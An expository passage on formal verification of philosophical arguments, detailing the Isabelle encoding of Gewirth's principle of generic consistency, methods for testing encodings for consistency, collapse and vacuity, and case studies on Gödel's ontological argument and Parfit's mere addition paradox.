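Step 5 turns a claim about what Ann needs into a claim about what other people owe her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two claims in between. Ann starts with "my freedom and well-being are necessary goods" and infers "I must have them". She then infers "other people should not interfere with my having them", which amounts to claiming a right. At this stage the right is only prudential, meaning that it protects her own interests. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights*, Gewirth describes a moral judgment as one whose maker also wants to uphold other people's interests. Ann doesn't make a moral judgment until step 13.

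The main objection is that "I must have it" doesn't imply "others should not take it". Suppose Ann and Ben are lost in a desert with enough water for one person. Ann can think she must have the water, and fight for it, without thinking Ben is wrong to try to take it. Kai Nielsen and other critics therefore accused Gewirth of confusing a "must" that expresses need with an "ought" that expresses duty.

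Gewirth defended the step with an indirect proof, which *Gewirth's Argument* (2019), a Pomona College course handout, sets out line by line. Suppose Ann denies that other people ought to refrain from interfering. Then she accepts that they may interfere, and therefore that it is permissible for her to lack freedom and well-being. But she has already accepted that she must have them, so she contradicts herself. However, the two claims conflict only if "must" and "permissible" refer to the same standard. In the desert, for example, Ann can accept that no rule forbids Ben to drink the water and still be determined to stop him.

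Beyleveld offers three other arguments. They start from a claim that he says most critics accept, namely that Ann ought, given her own purposes, to defend the conditions she needs in order to act:

- Ann can't do what she ought to do if Ben takes away her ability to act. To be consistent, she must therefore claim a right to that ability.
- Ann must be opposed to interference with her ability to act, and claiming a right is the only view about interference that requires this opposition.
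- If Ann decided to treat everybody impartially, she would have to accept that Ben has rights. Impartiality only makes her treat Ben's claims like her own, so her own must already have been claims to rights.

These arguments probably won't persuade someone who accepts the desert example. Ann's need for the water doesn't make it wrong for Ben to drink it, and people can oppose things without thinking them wrong, as a goalkeeper opposes goals. The critic can also reply that Ben's rights come from impartiality itself, not from anything Ann claimed beforehand.

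Step 13 faces another objection, and Bernard Williams gave an influential version of it. Even if Ann has to claim a right, her reason for claiming it is her own need, and Ben's needs are not hers. Beyleveld replies that Ann's needs determine only what she claims rights to. She has to claim rights at all, he argues, because she couldn't otherwise understand herself as an agent, and this applies equally to every agent.

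Gewirth also argued that being an agent is enough for having the rights. If Ann says she has them because of another quality, such as her intelligence, she has to accept that she would lose them without it. But an agent has to claim the rights whether or not she is intelligent. So Ann can't make them depend on anything except agency, and she has to accept that Ben has them too, because he is also an agent. Some critics answer that Ann still reasons as a particular agent who values her own purposes and not Ben's. Beyleveld thinks she can't separate being a particular agent from being an agent at all, because she has to understand what agents in general are to understand that she is one.

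Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, discusses a step that has attracted less attention, in which an agent claims a right only to what agents in general need. If Ann climbs mountains, she needs a rope as well as freedom and well-being, but she claims a right only to freedom and well-being. Bauhn explains this by arguing that prudence, as Gewirth understands it, requires her to identify with the role of an agent in general.

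Anyone who encodes the argument has to write down a postulate that leads from step 4 to step 5. Critics can then say whether they accept that postulate, though the encoding can't settle these disputes.

### Contexts and the agent's standpoint

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, published the encoding in October 2018. In April 2019 they added a stronger theorem and some example inferences. The encoding begins with these types, slightly condensed here:

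```
typedecl w                          (* possible worlds *)
typedecl e                          (* individuals *)
typedecl c                          (* contexts *)
type_synonym m = "c ⇒ w ⇒ bool"     (* sentence meanings *)
type_synonym p = "e ⇒ m"            (* properties *)
```

In the simpler embedding of Carmo and Jones's logic, a statement was a function from worlds to truth values. Here the function also takes a context, an idea from David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I", "here" and "now". If Ann and Ben both say "I am hungry", they use the same words but make different claims. According to Kaplan's *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, the context settles who "I" refers to in other possible worlds as well as in the actual one. When Ann says "I might have been asleep", she is talking about Ann, not about whoever would have been speaking instead.

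Kaplan's contexts have an agent, a position, a world and a time. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller keep only the agent and the world, which they represent with two functions, $\text{Agent}(c)$ and $\text{World}(c)$. They then distinguish three ways for a sentence to be true:

- $\lfloor\varphi\rfloor_c$ means that $\varphi$ is true in context $c$, at the world of that context.
- $\lfloor\varphi\rfloor^D$ means that $\varphi$ is true in this way in every context. Kaplan's logic counts such sentences as valid, and this is called indexical validity.
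- $\lfloor\varphi\rfloor$ means that $\varphi$ is true in every context at every world. This is ordinary modal validity.

"I am here now" is indexically valid but not modally valid. It is true whenever anybody says it, but the speaker could have been somewhere else, so it isn't true at every world. Modal validity implies indexical validity, but the converse fails. Nitpick finds a countermodel with one context and two worlds, in which a sentence is true at the world of the context and false at the other.

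Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use indexical validity to represent what is necessary from an agent's standpoint. They add an operator, $\Box^D$, to Kaplan's logic. The formula $\Box^D\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is indexically valid, and they read it as "$\varphi$ is true a priori". This suits Gewirth's idea that some judgments hold for any agent, because an indexically valid sentence is true whoever is speaking.

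However, $\Box^D$ lacks the subscript that Beyleveld's brackets use to show who must accept a claim, and the encoding has no term for accepting anything. It therefore can't distinguish "Ann must accept that Ben has a right" from "it is true in Ann's context that Ben has a right". Beyleveld's reply to Williams depends on this distinction, because he derives what Ann must accept about Ben from what she must accept about herself, not from her needs.

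### Primitive terms and definitions

The ethical part of the encoding has five primitive terms:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\text{Acts}(a,P)$ | $a$ acts on purpose $P$. |
| $\text{Needs}(a,M,P)$ | $a$ needs to have property $M$ in order to achieve $P$. |
| $\text{Good}(a,P)$ | $P$ is good for $a$. |
| $\text{FWB}(a)$ | $a$ has freedom and well-being. |
| $\text{Int}(b,\varphi)$ | $b$ successfully interferes with $\varphi$. |

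Purposes have the same type as sentence meanings, so acting on a purpose works like wanting something to be the case. Freedom and well-being are a single property, FWB, and Gewirth's three levels are left out. Nothing in the formal system connects the name FWB with freedom. Benzmüller and colleagues twice gloss it as "free will and well-being", and although free will is different from freedom, the proof is the same on either reading.

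The two definitions are short:

$$\text{PPA}(a) := \exists E\,\text{Acts}(a,E)$$

$$\text{RightTo}(a,M) := O_i\,\forall b\,\neg\text{Int}(b,M(a))$$

PPA stands for "prospective purposive agent". Gewirth included "prospective" to cover people who aren't acting now but can be expected to act later. The definition requires the person to be acting on a purpose, so it covers somebody asleep only if "acts on" is read loosely as "has".

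Under the other definition, Ann has a right to a property if there is an ideal obligation that nobody interferes with her having it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller remark that they could have used actual obligation instead. Ideal obligation seems the better choice, because an actual obligation disappears once nobody can fulfil it. With actual obligation in the definition, Ann would lose her right to freedom if somebody destroyed her freedom for good.

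The definition doesn't fully match Gewirth's concept of a right. A comment in the file describes the obligation as falling on every "(other)" individual, but the formula covers everybody, including Ann, so her right also obliges her not to interfere with her own freedom and well-being. Beyleveld's version of the theory has no such duty to oneself, because people can give up the protection of their rights. For the same reason, Ann should be able to release a surgeon from the duty not to interfere with her, but the definition doesn't allow this.

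### The postulates

The table gives all nine postulates about these terms. The interference postulate is modally valid, and the others are indexically valid.

| Name | Postulate | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Essential agency | $\forall a\,(\text{PPA}(a) \rightarrow \Box^D\,\text{PPA}(a))$ | Anyone who is an agent in one context is an agent in every context. |
| Goodness 1 | $\forall a\,\forall P\,(\text{Acts}(a,P) \rightarrow \text{Good}(a,P))$ | Any purpose that people act on is good for them. |
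| Goodness 2 | $\forall P\,\forall M\,\forall a\,(\text{Good}(a,P) \wedge \text{Needs}(a,M,P) \rightarrow \text{Good}(a,M(a)))$ | If a purpose is good for someone, so is having whatever they need for it. |
| Goodness 3 | $\forall \varphi\,\forall a\,(\Diamond_p\varphi \rightarrow O(\varphi \mid \Box^D\,\text{Good}(a,\varphi)))$ | If something is possible, it ought to be the case given that it is good for someone a priori. |
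| FWB 1 | $\forall P\,\forall a\,\text{Needs}(a,\text{FWB},P)$ | Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. |
| FWB 2 | $\forall a\,\Diamond_p\,\text{FWB}(a)$ | Everyone could have freedom and well-being. |
| FWB 3 | $\forall a\,\Diamond_p\neg\,\text{FWB}(a)$ | Everyone could lack freedom and well-being. |
| Ought to can | $O_i\varphi \rightarrow O_i\Diamond_a\varphi$ | If something ought to be the case, it ought to be an open possibility. |
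| Interference | $\exists b\,\text{Int}(b,\varphi) \leftrightarrow \neg\Diamond_a\varphi$ | Somebody interferes with something if and only if it is not an open possibility. |

Here $\Diamond_p\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in some possible alternative, and $\Diamond_a\varphi$ that it is true in some open one.

Goodness 1, Goodness 2 and FWB 1 come from Gewirth, and together they state steps 2 and 3 and most of step 4. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller supplied the rest. They say they added essential agency to make the argument logically correct, and they list three other premises that Gewirth's text left implicit and the encoding revealed: Goodness 3, the interference postulate and the principle that "ought" implies "ought to can". They present FWB 2 and FWB 3 as part of the concept of freedom and well-being. These two also have a technical purpose, because in Carmo and Jones's logic nothing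 impossible or unavoidable can be an ideal obligation.

Goodness 3 leads from value to obligation. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as the idea of "seeking the good" and as the weakest premise they could find that made the proof work. They kept it weak by including $\Box^D$, so that a passing wish for ice cream creates no obligation. But its conclusion is still very strong, because the operator $O$ doesn't record whose purposes an obligation serves. At this stage of the argument, Gewirth has only shown that Ann ought to seek freedom and well-being for the sake of her own purposes. In the encoding, it simply ought to be the case that Ann has freedom and well-being. A critic unmoved by Ann's need for the water would reject the postulate here.

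"Ought implies ought to can" strengthens the familiar principle that whatever ought to be the case is possible. For example, if Ann ought to return Ben's book, then it ought to be the case that she still can. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller support it with a passage in which Gewirth says that an obligation to do X implies "I ought not to be prevented from doing X". This implication is plausible for returning a book, but less so for obligations that come with a role. A defence lawyer ought to get the client acquitted, but it doesn't follow that the prosecutor ought not to prevent it.

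Combined with the interference postulate, this principle implies that if Ann ideally ought to have a property, she has a right to it. The postulate makes "nobody interferes with $\varphi$" equivalent to "$\varphi$ is an open possibility", so having a right to something means there is an ideal obligation that it remain open. The encoding gets from "ought" to "right" with one postulate, where Beyleveld needed three arguments.

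### Why the interference postulate is modally valid

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller note that they had to make the interference postulate true at every world. When the postulate was only indexically valid, neither the provers nor the model finders could determine whether the argument still worked.

A small countermodel shows that it doesn't. Suppose there is one individual, Ann, one context and two worlds. Each world has both worlds as possible alternatives but only itself as an open alternative. The context belongs to world 1, where Ann has freedom and well-being, and she lacks them in world 2. She acts on some purpose, everything is good for her, and she needs everything that the postulates require. Given any set of worlds, a statement is obligatory if it is true in at least one of them. This model satisfies Carmo and Jones's conditions and all the other postulates.

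If the interference postulate has to hold only in world 1, we can stipulate that nobody interferes with anything in world 2. Then nobody interferes with Ann's freedom and well-being in either world. But something is ideally obligatory only if it is false in some possible alternative, so non-interference isn't obligatory and Ann has no right. The modally valid postulate excludes this model because Ann's freedom and well-being are not an open possibility in world 2, so somebody must be interfering with them there.

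### The proof

The proof picks an arbitrary context and an arbitrary purpose $E$. The table follows it for Ann, with $F$ short for $\text{FWB}(\text{Ann})$.

| Result | Reason | Beyleveld's step |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{Acts}(\text{Ann},E)$, so Ann is an agent | Assumption and definition of PPA | 1 |
| $\text{Good}(\text{Ann},E)$ | Goodness 1 | 2 |
| $\text{Needs}(\text{Ann},\text{FWB},P)$ for every $P$ | FWB 1 | 3 |
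| $\Box^D\,\text{Good}(\text{Ann},F)$ | Goodness 2, applied in every context | 4 |
| $O(F \mid \Box^D\,\text{Good}(\text{Ann},F))$ | Goodness 3 and FWB 2 | |
| $O_i F$ | A theorem of the logic, with FWB 2 and FWB 3 | |
| $O_i\Diamond_a F$ | Ought to can | |
| $O_i\,\forall b\,\neg\text{Int}(b,F)$ | Interference | |
| Ann has a right to freedom and well-being | Definition of a right | 5 |

Step 2 establishes only that $E$ is good for Ann in the chosen context, but in step 4 $\Box^D$ requires her freedom and well-being to be good for her in every context. Essential agency can justify this stronger claim. If Ann is an agent in the chosen context, then in every other context she also acts on some purpose, though perhaps a different one. That purpose is good for her by Goodness 1, she needs freedom and well-being for it by FWB 1, and so they are good for her by Goodness 2.

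The published proof in the Isabelle file *GewirthArgument* uses Goodness 3 and FWB 2 to derive that something is good for Ann in every context. It does not use the fact that she acts, which is an early sign that Goodness 3 is too strong.

The theorem that leads to $O_i F$ removes the condition from a conditional obligation. If $B$ ought to be the case given $A$, $A$ is true in all possible alternatives, and $B$ is true in some of those alternatives and false in others, then $B$ is an ideal obligation. The condition here, $\Box^D\,\text{Good}(\text{Ann},F)$, has the same truth value at every world, so it holds at all of them once step 4 has established it.

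Four results separate step 4 from step 5, and none of them uses a postulate taken directly from Gewirth. The encoding therefore confirms that his explicit premises need supplementing where critics had said they did. It also lets critics say more precisely which premise they dispute. Anyone who accepts the logic, the definition of a right and step 4 can avoid step 5 only by rejecting Goodness 3, "ought to can", the interference postulate or the contingency of freedom and well-being.

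According to Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, an ordinary laptop checks the whole proof in under a second. Automated provers suggested some of its intermediate steps and can find each of the smaller proofs inside it.

### The weak and strong theorems

The 2018 version contained only the weak theorem:

$$\forall c\,\lfloor \text{PPA}(\text{Agent}(c)) \rightarrow \text{RightTo}(\text{Agent}(c), \text{FWB})\rfloor_c$$

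In every context, if the agent of that context is a purposive agent, then he or she has a right to freedom and well-being. Ann can say "I have this right", and so can Ben. The strong theorem, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added in 2019, is about everybody in every context:

$$\lfloor \forall x\,(\text{PPA}(x) \rightarrow \text{RightTo}(x, \text{FWB}))\rfloor^D$$

Ann can now say "Ben has this right" as well. The weak theorem follows from the strong one.

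The difference matters because a consistent egoist could accept the weak theorem. If all agents claim the right for themselves and deny it to everybody else, each can still truthfully say they have claimed it. Beyleveld calls this distributive universality and says that Gewirth needs collective universality, in which each agent accepts everybody's right. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote that the weak theorem moves from "I" to all individuals by logic alone, without a universal moral principle, as Gewirth required. But critics such as Williams could grant that step, because their objection is that Ann needn't accept Ben's right.

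The strong theorem does include Ben's right. Its proof is almost identical to the weak theorem's, with an arbitrary individual in place of the agent of the context. This substitution works because none of the postulates mentions the agent of a context. Goodness 3 applies to what is good for anybody, so in Ann's context it already creates an obligation to bring about what is good a priori for Ben. An egoist could accept Goodness 3 about herself and reject it about Ben. The generalisation is therefore a matter of logic, but it depends on a premise that is already impartial.

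### The example with X and Y

The 2019 version ends with two contexts, X and Y. If X is Ann's context and Y is Ben's, the example runs as follows:

1. In X, Ann is an agent. This is an assumption.
2. In Y, Ann is also an agent, by essential agency.
3. In Y, Ben is an agent. This is another assumption.
4. In Y, Ben has a right to freedom and well-being, by the weak theorem.
5. In Y, Ann has this right too, by the strong theorem.
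6. In Y, there is an ideal obligation that nobody interfere with Ann's freedom and well-being, by the definition of a right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the second line as a kind of ability to recognise other agents, on which Kornai's proposal for constraining AI also relies. This description is very generous, since the postulate makes Ann an agent in Ben's context whether or not he has noticed her. Beyleveld treats recognition as a practical problem, because nobody can be certain that anyone else is an agent. His solution is that Ben should, as a precaution, treat anyone who behaves like an agent as one. Ben violates nobody's rights if he mistakenly treats Ann as an agent, but he may violate hers if he mistakenly treats her as a non-agent.

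### The consistency checks

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked the axioms for consistency as they added them. Every Nitpick search from the second row of the table onwards was limited to one context and one individual.

| Axioms included | Result |
|---|---|
| The logic with contexts | Nitpick finds a model. |
| Also essential agency and Goodness 1–3 | Nitpick finds a model with one world. |
| Also FWB 1 | Nitpick finds a model with one world. |
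| Also FWB 2 and FWB 3 | Nitpick finds no model with one world but finds one with two. |
| Also "ought to can" and interference | Nitpick finds a model with two worlds. |
| Also the assumptions about X and Y | Nitpick finds a model with two worlds. |

FWB 2 and FWB 3 require a second world because the single individual must have freedom and well-being in one possible alternative and lack them in another. In the first check, another model finder, Nunchaku, reported that there was no model, which surprised the authors. Nitpick's model shows that the axioms are consistent, so Nunchaku's failed search doesn't count against them.

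Each of these models proves consistency, but a model with one individual poorly illustrates a theory about how people should treat each other, because only Ann could interfere with Ann's freedom. In the last check, X and Y have to be the same context and their agents the same person, so Nitpick never had to construct a case in which one person recognises another's rights. Models with two people and two contexts do exist, and asking Nitpick for one would have tested the example better.

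Tests with Nitpick also showed that adding contexts doesn't cause collapse, since even under indexical validity, what is true need not be obligatory or unavoidable. But the published file runs these tests before adding any of the postulates about agents, goodness and interference, and doesn't repeat the tests afterwards.

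## Testing an encoding

The consistency checks on the Gewirth encoding are a good start, but a consistent encoding can still imply claims that contradict the theory. The table gives a fuller procedure.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Find a model of the axioms. | The axioms are consistent. | If a prover derives "False", everything follows from them. |
| Prove the theorems that the theory claims. | They follow, though perhaps for the wrong reason. | If there is a countermodel, a premise is missing or too weak. |
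| Find countermodels to statements that the theory rejects. | Those particular statements don't follow. | If there is a proof, a postulate or the logic is too strong. |
| Find countermodels to "whatever is so ought to be so" and "whatever is possible ought to be so". | Each has at least one exception. | "Ought" no longer distinguishes anything. |
| Delete each premise and try the proof again. | If a countermodel appears, the proof needed that premise. | If the proof still works, the premise is idle. |
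| Find a model in which all of a theorem's hypotheses are true. | The theorem applies to some possible case. | If they contradict the axioms, the theorem is true only because it never applies. |
| Read the models. | They describe situations that the theory allows. | The postulates allow situations that the theory excludes, or the models are too simple to be informative. |

Any of the searches can also end with neither a proof nor a model, which is not evidence either way. Benzmüller and colleagues recommend running checks throughout the work. If a contradiction appears just after the author adds a postulate, the new postulate is a likely place to look for the problem.

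### Reading the results

A consistency test can check the wrong axioms. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, warns that without Nitpick's `user_axioms` setting, a search can succeed by finding a model that ignores the author's postulates. An inconsistent encoding could then seem to pass.

A proof can mislead too, because a shallow embedding works with the meanings of formulas, not with the theory's own rules of inference. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) point out in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* that such an embedding may therefore prove artefacts, which are statements that hold in the embedding but don't follow from the theory's axioms and rules. Completeness theorems rule this out for the usual modal logics. For a theory without such a theorem, Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta add a layer to the embedding in which proofs may use only the theory's axioms and rules.

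Models are often easier to learn from than proofs. Parent and Benzmüller (2023) found in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* that Isabelle's automatic provers list the facts they used but don't give a readable derivation, whereas Nitpick displays the whole model. In one experiment, they considered the principle that fulfilling one duty doesn't cancel another. They asked whether this principle can hold when betterness has a certain structural defect, and Nitpick found a model in which it does. But when they read the model, they saw that neither duty existed in it, so there was nothing to cancel. The model shows that the principle can hold, but it shows little about cases in which people have duties.

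### Collapse

A consistency test can easily miss a collapse. Suppose a faulty encoding in standard deontic logic implies that whatever is possible ought to be so. If Ann could either return Ben's book or keep it, then she ought to return it and ought not to, which is inconsistent in this logic. The axioms can still have models, but only ones in which nothing could have been otherwise. Any model with a single world meets that condition, and Nitpick tries small models first. The author should therefore search for a model in which Ann could either return the book or keep it.

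A countermodel to "whatever is so ought to be so" needs only one statement that is true but not obligatory. If that statement is about the weather, for example, the encoding might still imply that Ann ought to do whatever she does. So it's worth repeating the test with the statements the theory is about.

### Idle premises and vacuous theorems

Kirchner and colleagues mention that Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta reconstructed Anselm's argument for the existence of God with three premises, and later found with an automatic prover that one of the three was enough. An unneeded premise may well be true, but its author was wrong about what the argument depends on. In ethics this can be a sign that another premise is too strong, as in the Gewirth encoding, where the published proof doesn't use the fact that Ann acts.

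Proof assistants can list the axioms that a proof uses, but a different proof might need fewer. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, found that one of his own proofs depended on the existence of at least one individual only because an automatic simplification step had happened to use it. To show that a theorem needs a premise, one has to delete the premise and find a countermodel, in which the remaining premises are true and the theorem is false. If the theorem still follows without the premise, it's best to leave that premise out while testing the others, because two premises may each be unnecessary only while the other is present. For example, if Ann has both promised to pay Ben and signed a contract to pay him, either fact may be enough to give her a duty to pay, so one of them can be deleted but not both.

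Vacuous theorems are harder to notice because their proofs are correct. Under the strongest set of postulates about Ann and Ben, for example, nobody could be stranded (unfree without interference). If we add a term for rescue, these are both theorems:

- Whoever is stranded ought to be rescued.
- Whoever is stranded ought not to be rescued.

An author who tested only the sentence in favour of rescue would think the encoding had passed. Asking for a model in which somebody is stranded avoids this mistake. Benzmüller does this kind of check for a central theorem in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, using Nitpick to find a model of the theorem's hypotheses.

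### Gödel's ontological argument

Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God has been through many of these tests. It's a helpful comparison for ethics because its only primitive term, "positive", is a value term. Informally, the positive properties are the ones that a perfect being should have. A being is Godlike if it has all of them. The logician Dana Scott's version has five postulates:

- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
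- Whatever a positive property necessarily entails is also positive.
- Being Godlike is positive.
- Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- Existing necessarily is positive.

Something exists necessarily if each of its essences necessarily belongs to something. For Scott, an essence of a thing is a property that the thing has and that necessarily entails all its other properties. Gödel's manuscript of 1970 left out the requirement that the thing has the property. In 2013 an automatic prover called Leo-II found that this makes the axioms inconsistent. Here is the contradiction, in the simple case where every world is a possible alternative to itself:

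1. Nothing has the property of being different from itself, so this property entails every other property. By Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything.
2. Nothing could ever have this essence, so nothing exists necessarily.
3. Existing necessarily is therefore a property that nothing could have, and so it also entails every property.
4. Existing necessarily is positive, so every property is positive.
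5. This contradicts the postulate that only one of a property and its negation is positive.

According to Kirchner and colleagues, philosophers had missed the inconsistency, and Leo-II found it partly by trying out the property of being different from oneself. Scott had added the missing condition when he copied out Gödel's notes, which makes the axioms consistent.

When Benzmüller moved this work from Isabelle to Lean, he had to add the assumption that at least one possible world exists, which is built into Isabelle but not Lean. If there are no worlds, every axiom is true "at every world", so even Gödel's original axioms have a model.

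Scott's version passes the consistency test but fails the test for collapse, because it implies that whatever is true is necessarily true. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had noticed this, and automatic provers later confirmed it. Suppose it's raining:

1. The Godlike being has the property of being such that it is raining.
2. Being Godlike is an essence of that being, so it necessarily entails this property.
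3. A Godlike being exists in every possible world, so it is raining in every possible world.

The same argument applies to anything anybody does. If Ann steals the book, she couldn't have done otherwise, so a duty not to steal it would make no sense.

Benzmüller traces the collapse to the postulate that positive properties are necessarily positive. His model has two possible worlds and one individual, who exists in both. A property is positive in a world if the individual has it there. The individual is therefore Godlike in both worlds, even if it rains in only one of them. In that case, "being such that it is raining" is positive only in the rainy world, so positive properties aren't necessarily positive.

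He also proves a more general result. Suppose that in each world:

- a property that everything has is positive, and one that nothing has is not;
- any property that applies to everything a positive property applies to is also positive;
- the conjunction of two positive properties is positive;
- of any property and its negation, at least one is positive.

"Being such that it is raining" is then positive in exactly the worlds where it is raining. If positive properties are necessarily positive, it must be raining in every alternative to a rainy world. Conversely, if every truth is necessary, as the collapse implies, then positive properties are necessarily positive. So given these four conditions, the postulate and the collapse are equivalent.

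The postulate fits the common view that basic truths about value couldn't have been different. It causes trouble because the formal language also counts "being such that it is raining" as a property, which is probably not what anyone has in mind when they call a property good. The logician Srećko Kovač keeps the axioms and avoids the general collapse by excluding such properties. Anderson and Fitting instead change the axioms or what "positive" applies to. Kovač has also argued that Gödel didn't regard the collapse as a defect. If he's right, the collapse isn't an unwanted theorem in an encoding of Gödel's own views, although it would be in almost any theory of what people ought to do.

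### The mere addition paradox

Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox compares three populations:

- In A, everybody has a very good life.
- A+ contains the same people with equally good lives, plus another group whose lives are less good but still worth living.
- B is as large as A+, and everybody in it has the same quality of life. This is slightly above the average in A+ but below the average in A.

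Three judgments seem plausible. A is better than B. A+ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse. B is better than A+, because it has higher average welfare and is more equal. If "at least as good as" is transitive, these judgments contradict each other. People who give up the first judgment can repeat the reasoning until they reach what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than A. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others have proposed giving up transitivity instead.

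Parent and Benzmüller encoded the three judgments in system E, which ranks possible worlds by betterness. They represented each population as a statement that may be true in several worlds. "A is at least as good as B" means that A is permitted given that A or B is true. "A is better than B" means that A is permitted and B is forbidden under that condition.

These definitions depend on which worlds are best, and Parent and Benzmüller tried three rules:

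- Optimality: a world is best if it is at least as good as every world that satisfies the condition.
- Maximality: a world is best if no world that satisfies the condition is better than it. This differs from optimality when some worlds are incomparable.
- Lewis's rule: there needn't be any best worlds. Y is obligatory given X if X is impossible, or if there is a world with both X and Y such that every X-world at least as good as it is also a Y-world.

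They combined each rule with several properties of the betterness relation between worlds. Totality means that any two worlds are comparable. Quasi-transitivity requires only "better than" to be transitive, not "at least as good as". Acyclicity is weaker still and rules out only chains of better and better worlds that return to their starting point. In an interval order, equal goodness need not be transitive. For example, each drink in a series may be as good as the next because the difference is too small to notice, although the last is better than the first. The table gives the results for the three judgments.

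| Property of betterness | Optimality | Maximality | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Transitivity and totality | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Transitivity | inconsistent | inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds | inconsistent |
| Interval order | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Quasi-transitivity | consistent | inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds | consistent |
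| Acyclicity | consistent | consistent | consistent |

An inconsistency can be the correct result here. The judgments are supposed to conflict if betterness is transitive and total, so an encoding in which they didn't would be suspect.

Acyclicity gives the most natural way to avoid the contradiction. It allows a model with one world for each population, in which A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A and A+ are equally good. Quasi-transitivity rules this model out because it would require A to be better than A+.

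With quasi-transitivity and optimality, the judgments are still consistent, but it's worth looking at how. Here is a model with one world for A, one for A+ and two for B:

- The A world is better than both B worlds and as good as the A+ world.
- The two B worlds are equally good.
- The A+ world is as good as one of the B worlds and incomparable with the other.

Quasi-transitivity holds here, since no world is better than a world that is itself better than another. Among the worlds where A+ or B holds, the only optimal one is the B world that is as good as the A+ world. The A+ world isn't optimal because it is not at least as good as the other B world. So the encoding counts B as better than A+, although neither B world is better than the A+ world.

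Parfit preferred B because it has a higher average and more equality, reasons that have nothing to do with incomparable worlds. The model therefore passes the consistency test but doesn't capture his judgment very well.

With quasi-transitivity and maximality, the judgments require infinitely many worlds:

1. A+ is at least as good as A, so there is an A+ world that no A world or A+ world is better than.
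2. B is better than A+, so some world is better than this A+ world, and it can only be a B world.
3. A is better than B, so some A world or B world is better than that B world. By quasi-transitivity it is also better than the original A+ world, so it can't be an A world and must be another B world.
4. The same reasoning applies to the new B world, and so on forever. The series never returns to an earlier world, because each world is better than all the earlier ones.

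Isabelle's provers derived the contradiction for up to seven worlds but timed out on larger numbers, so Parent and Benzmüller proved the general result by hand. They regard allowing infinite series of better worlds as a questionable way to avoid the paradox, because under maximality everything is obligatory given a condition that has no best worlds. They write in their summary that quasi-transitivity avoids the paradox whichever rule one uses, but their own results include an exception for finite models.

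### Computational hermeneutics

The tests assume that the author knows what should follow, but a philosophical text is often too vague to settle that. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) describes computational hermeneutics, a method for working out the interpretation and the formalization together. The interpreter writes a rough formalization, tests it, changes the axioms, definitions or logic, and tests it again. A formula that keeps proving useful becomes a meaning postulate. The interpreter cannot test a sentence alone, because an argument's validity depends on how all its sentences are formalized.

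They used this method on an argument for the existence of God by the philosopher E. J. Lowe. Nitpick found a countermodel to the first formalization. The argument was valid after the second round of changes, but they continued to a seventh, looking for a simpler and philosophically more satisfying version. The result separates Lowe's premises from postulates about terms such as "necessary being", and one of the postulates constrains the modal logic.

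To compare formalizations, they borrow two criteria from the philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. A formalization is reliable if it doesn't make intuitively bad arguments valid, and it is more ambitious the more intuitively good arguments it makes valid. Reliability corresponds to finding countermodels to what the theory rejects, and ambitiousness corresponds to proving what it claims. In *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller extend the method to a debate about climate engineering, where a formalization should also preserve the relations of support and attack between arguments.

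The method draws heavily on reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust both their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Nelson Goodman proposed this idea to justify rules of inductive reasoning, and John Rawls made it popular in ethics. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller are cautious about the term because they want a process with a clear stopping point that a computer could recognise.

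One objection is that testing this way is circular, because the encoder decides what ought to follow and then changes the postulates until it does, so the encoding is bound to pass. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller accept that interpretation is circular but call the circularity "virtuous", since people can't understand the parts of a text without the whole, or the whole without its parts. They add that the computer provides evidence that doesn't depend on one person's opinion, because anybody who accepts the logic can check a proof or a countermodel.

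This reply only partly succeeds. A computer can check impartially what follows from the postulates, but it can't judge what should follow. The method also begins with the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that an argument is valid and looks for premises that make it so. If the interpreter had to supply the premises, as in the Gewirth encoding, the proof is poor evidence that the original argument was valid.

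Encoders can't choose all the consequences of their postulates. For example, nobody working on Gödel's argument wanted the contradiction that Leo-II found. Encoders can also make the tests more independent by taking them from the theorist's own examples and from critics, and by setting some aside until the postulates are finished. Lavanya Singh's shared set of tests for encodings of Kant's categorical imperative is also more independent, because nobody can tailor it to a single encoding.

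### Limits of the searches

Gödel's argument also provides an example in which a search for finite countermodels can't succeed. One version of his axioms requires only that the conjunction of two positive properties be positive. The provers found no proof that this version implies that a Godlike being is possible, and Nitpick found no countermodel. Benzmüller shows that both searches were bound to fail, because countermodels exist but all of them are infinite.

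His countermodel has one world, and its individuals are the natural numbers. He chooses the positive properties so that all the axioms hold and every property that only finitely many numbers lack is positive. "Being different from 7" is therefore positive, and so is "being different from $n$" for every other number $n$. A Godlike number would have to be different from every number, including itself, so there isn't one. If there are only finitely many individuals and worlds, there are only finitely many properties, so combining the positive ones two at a time eventually combines them all. Being Godlike is then positive, so a Godlike being is possible.

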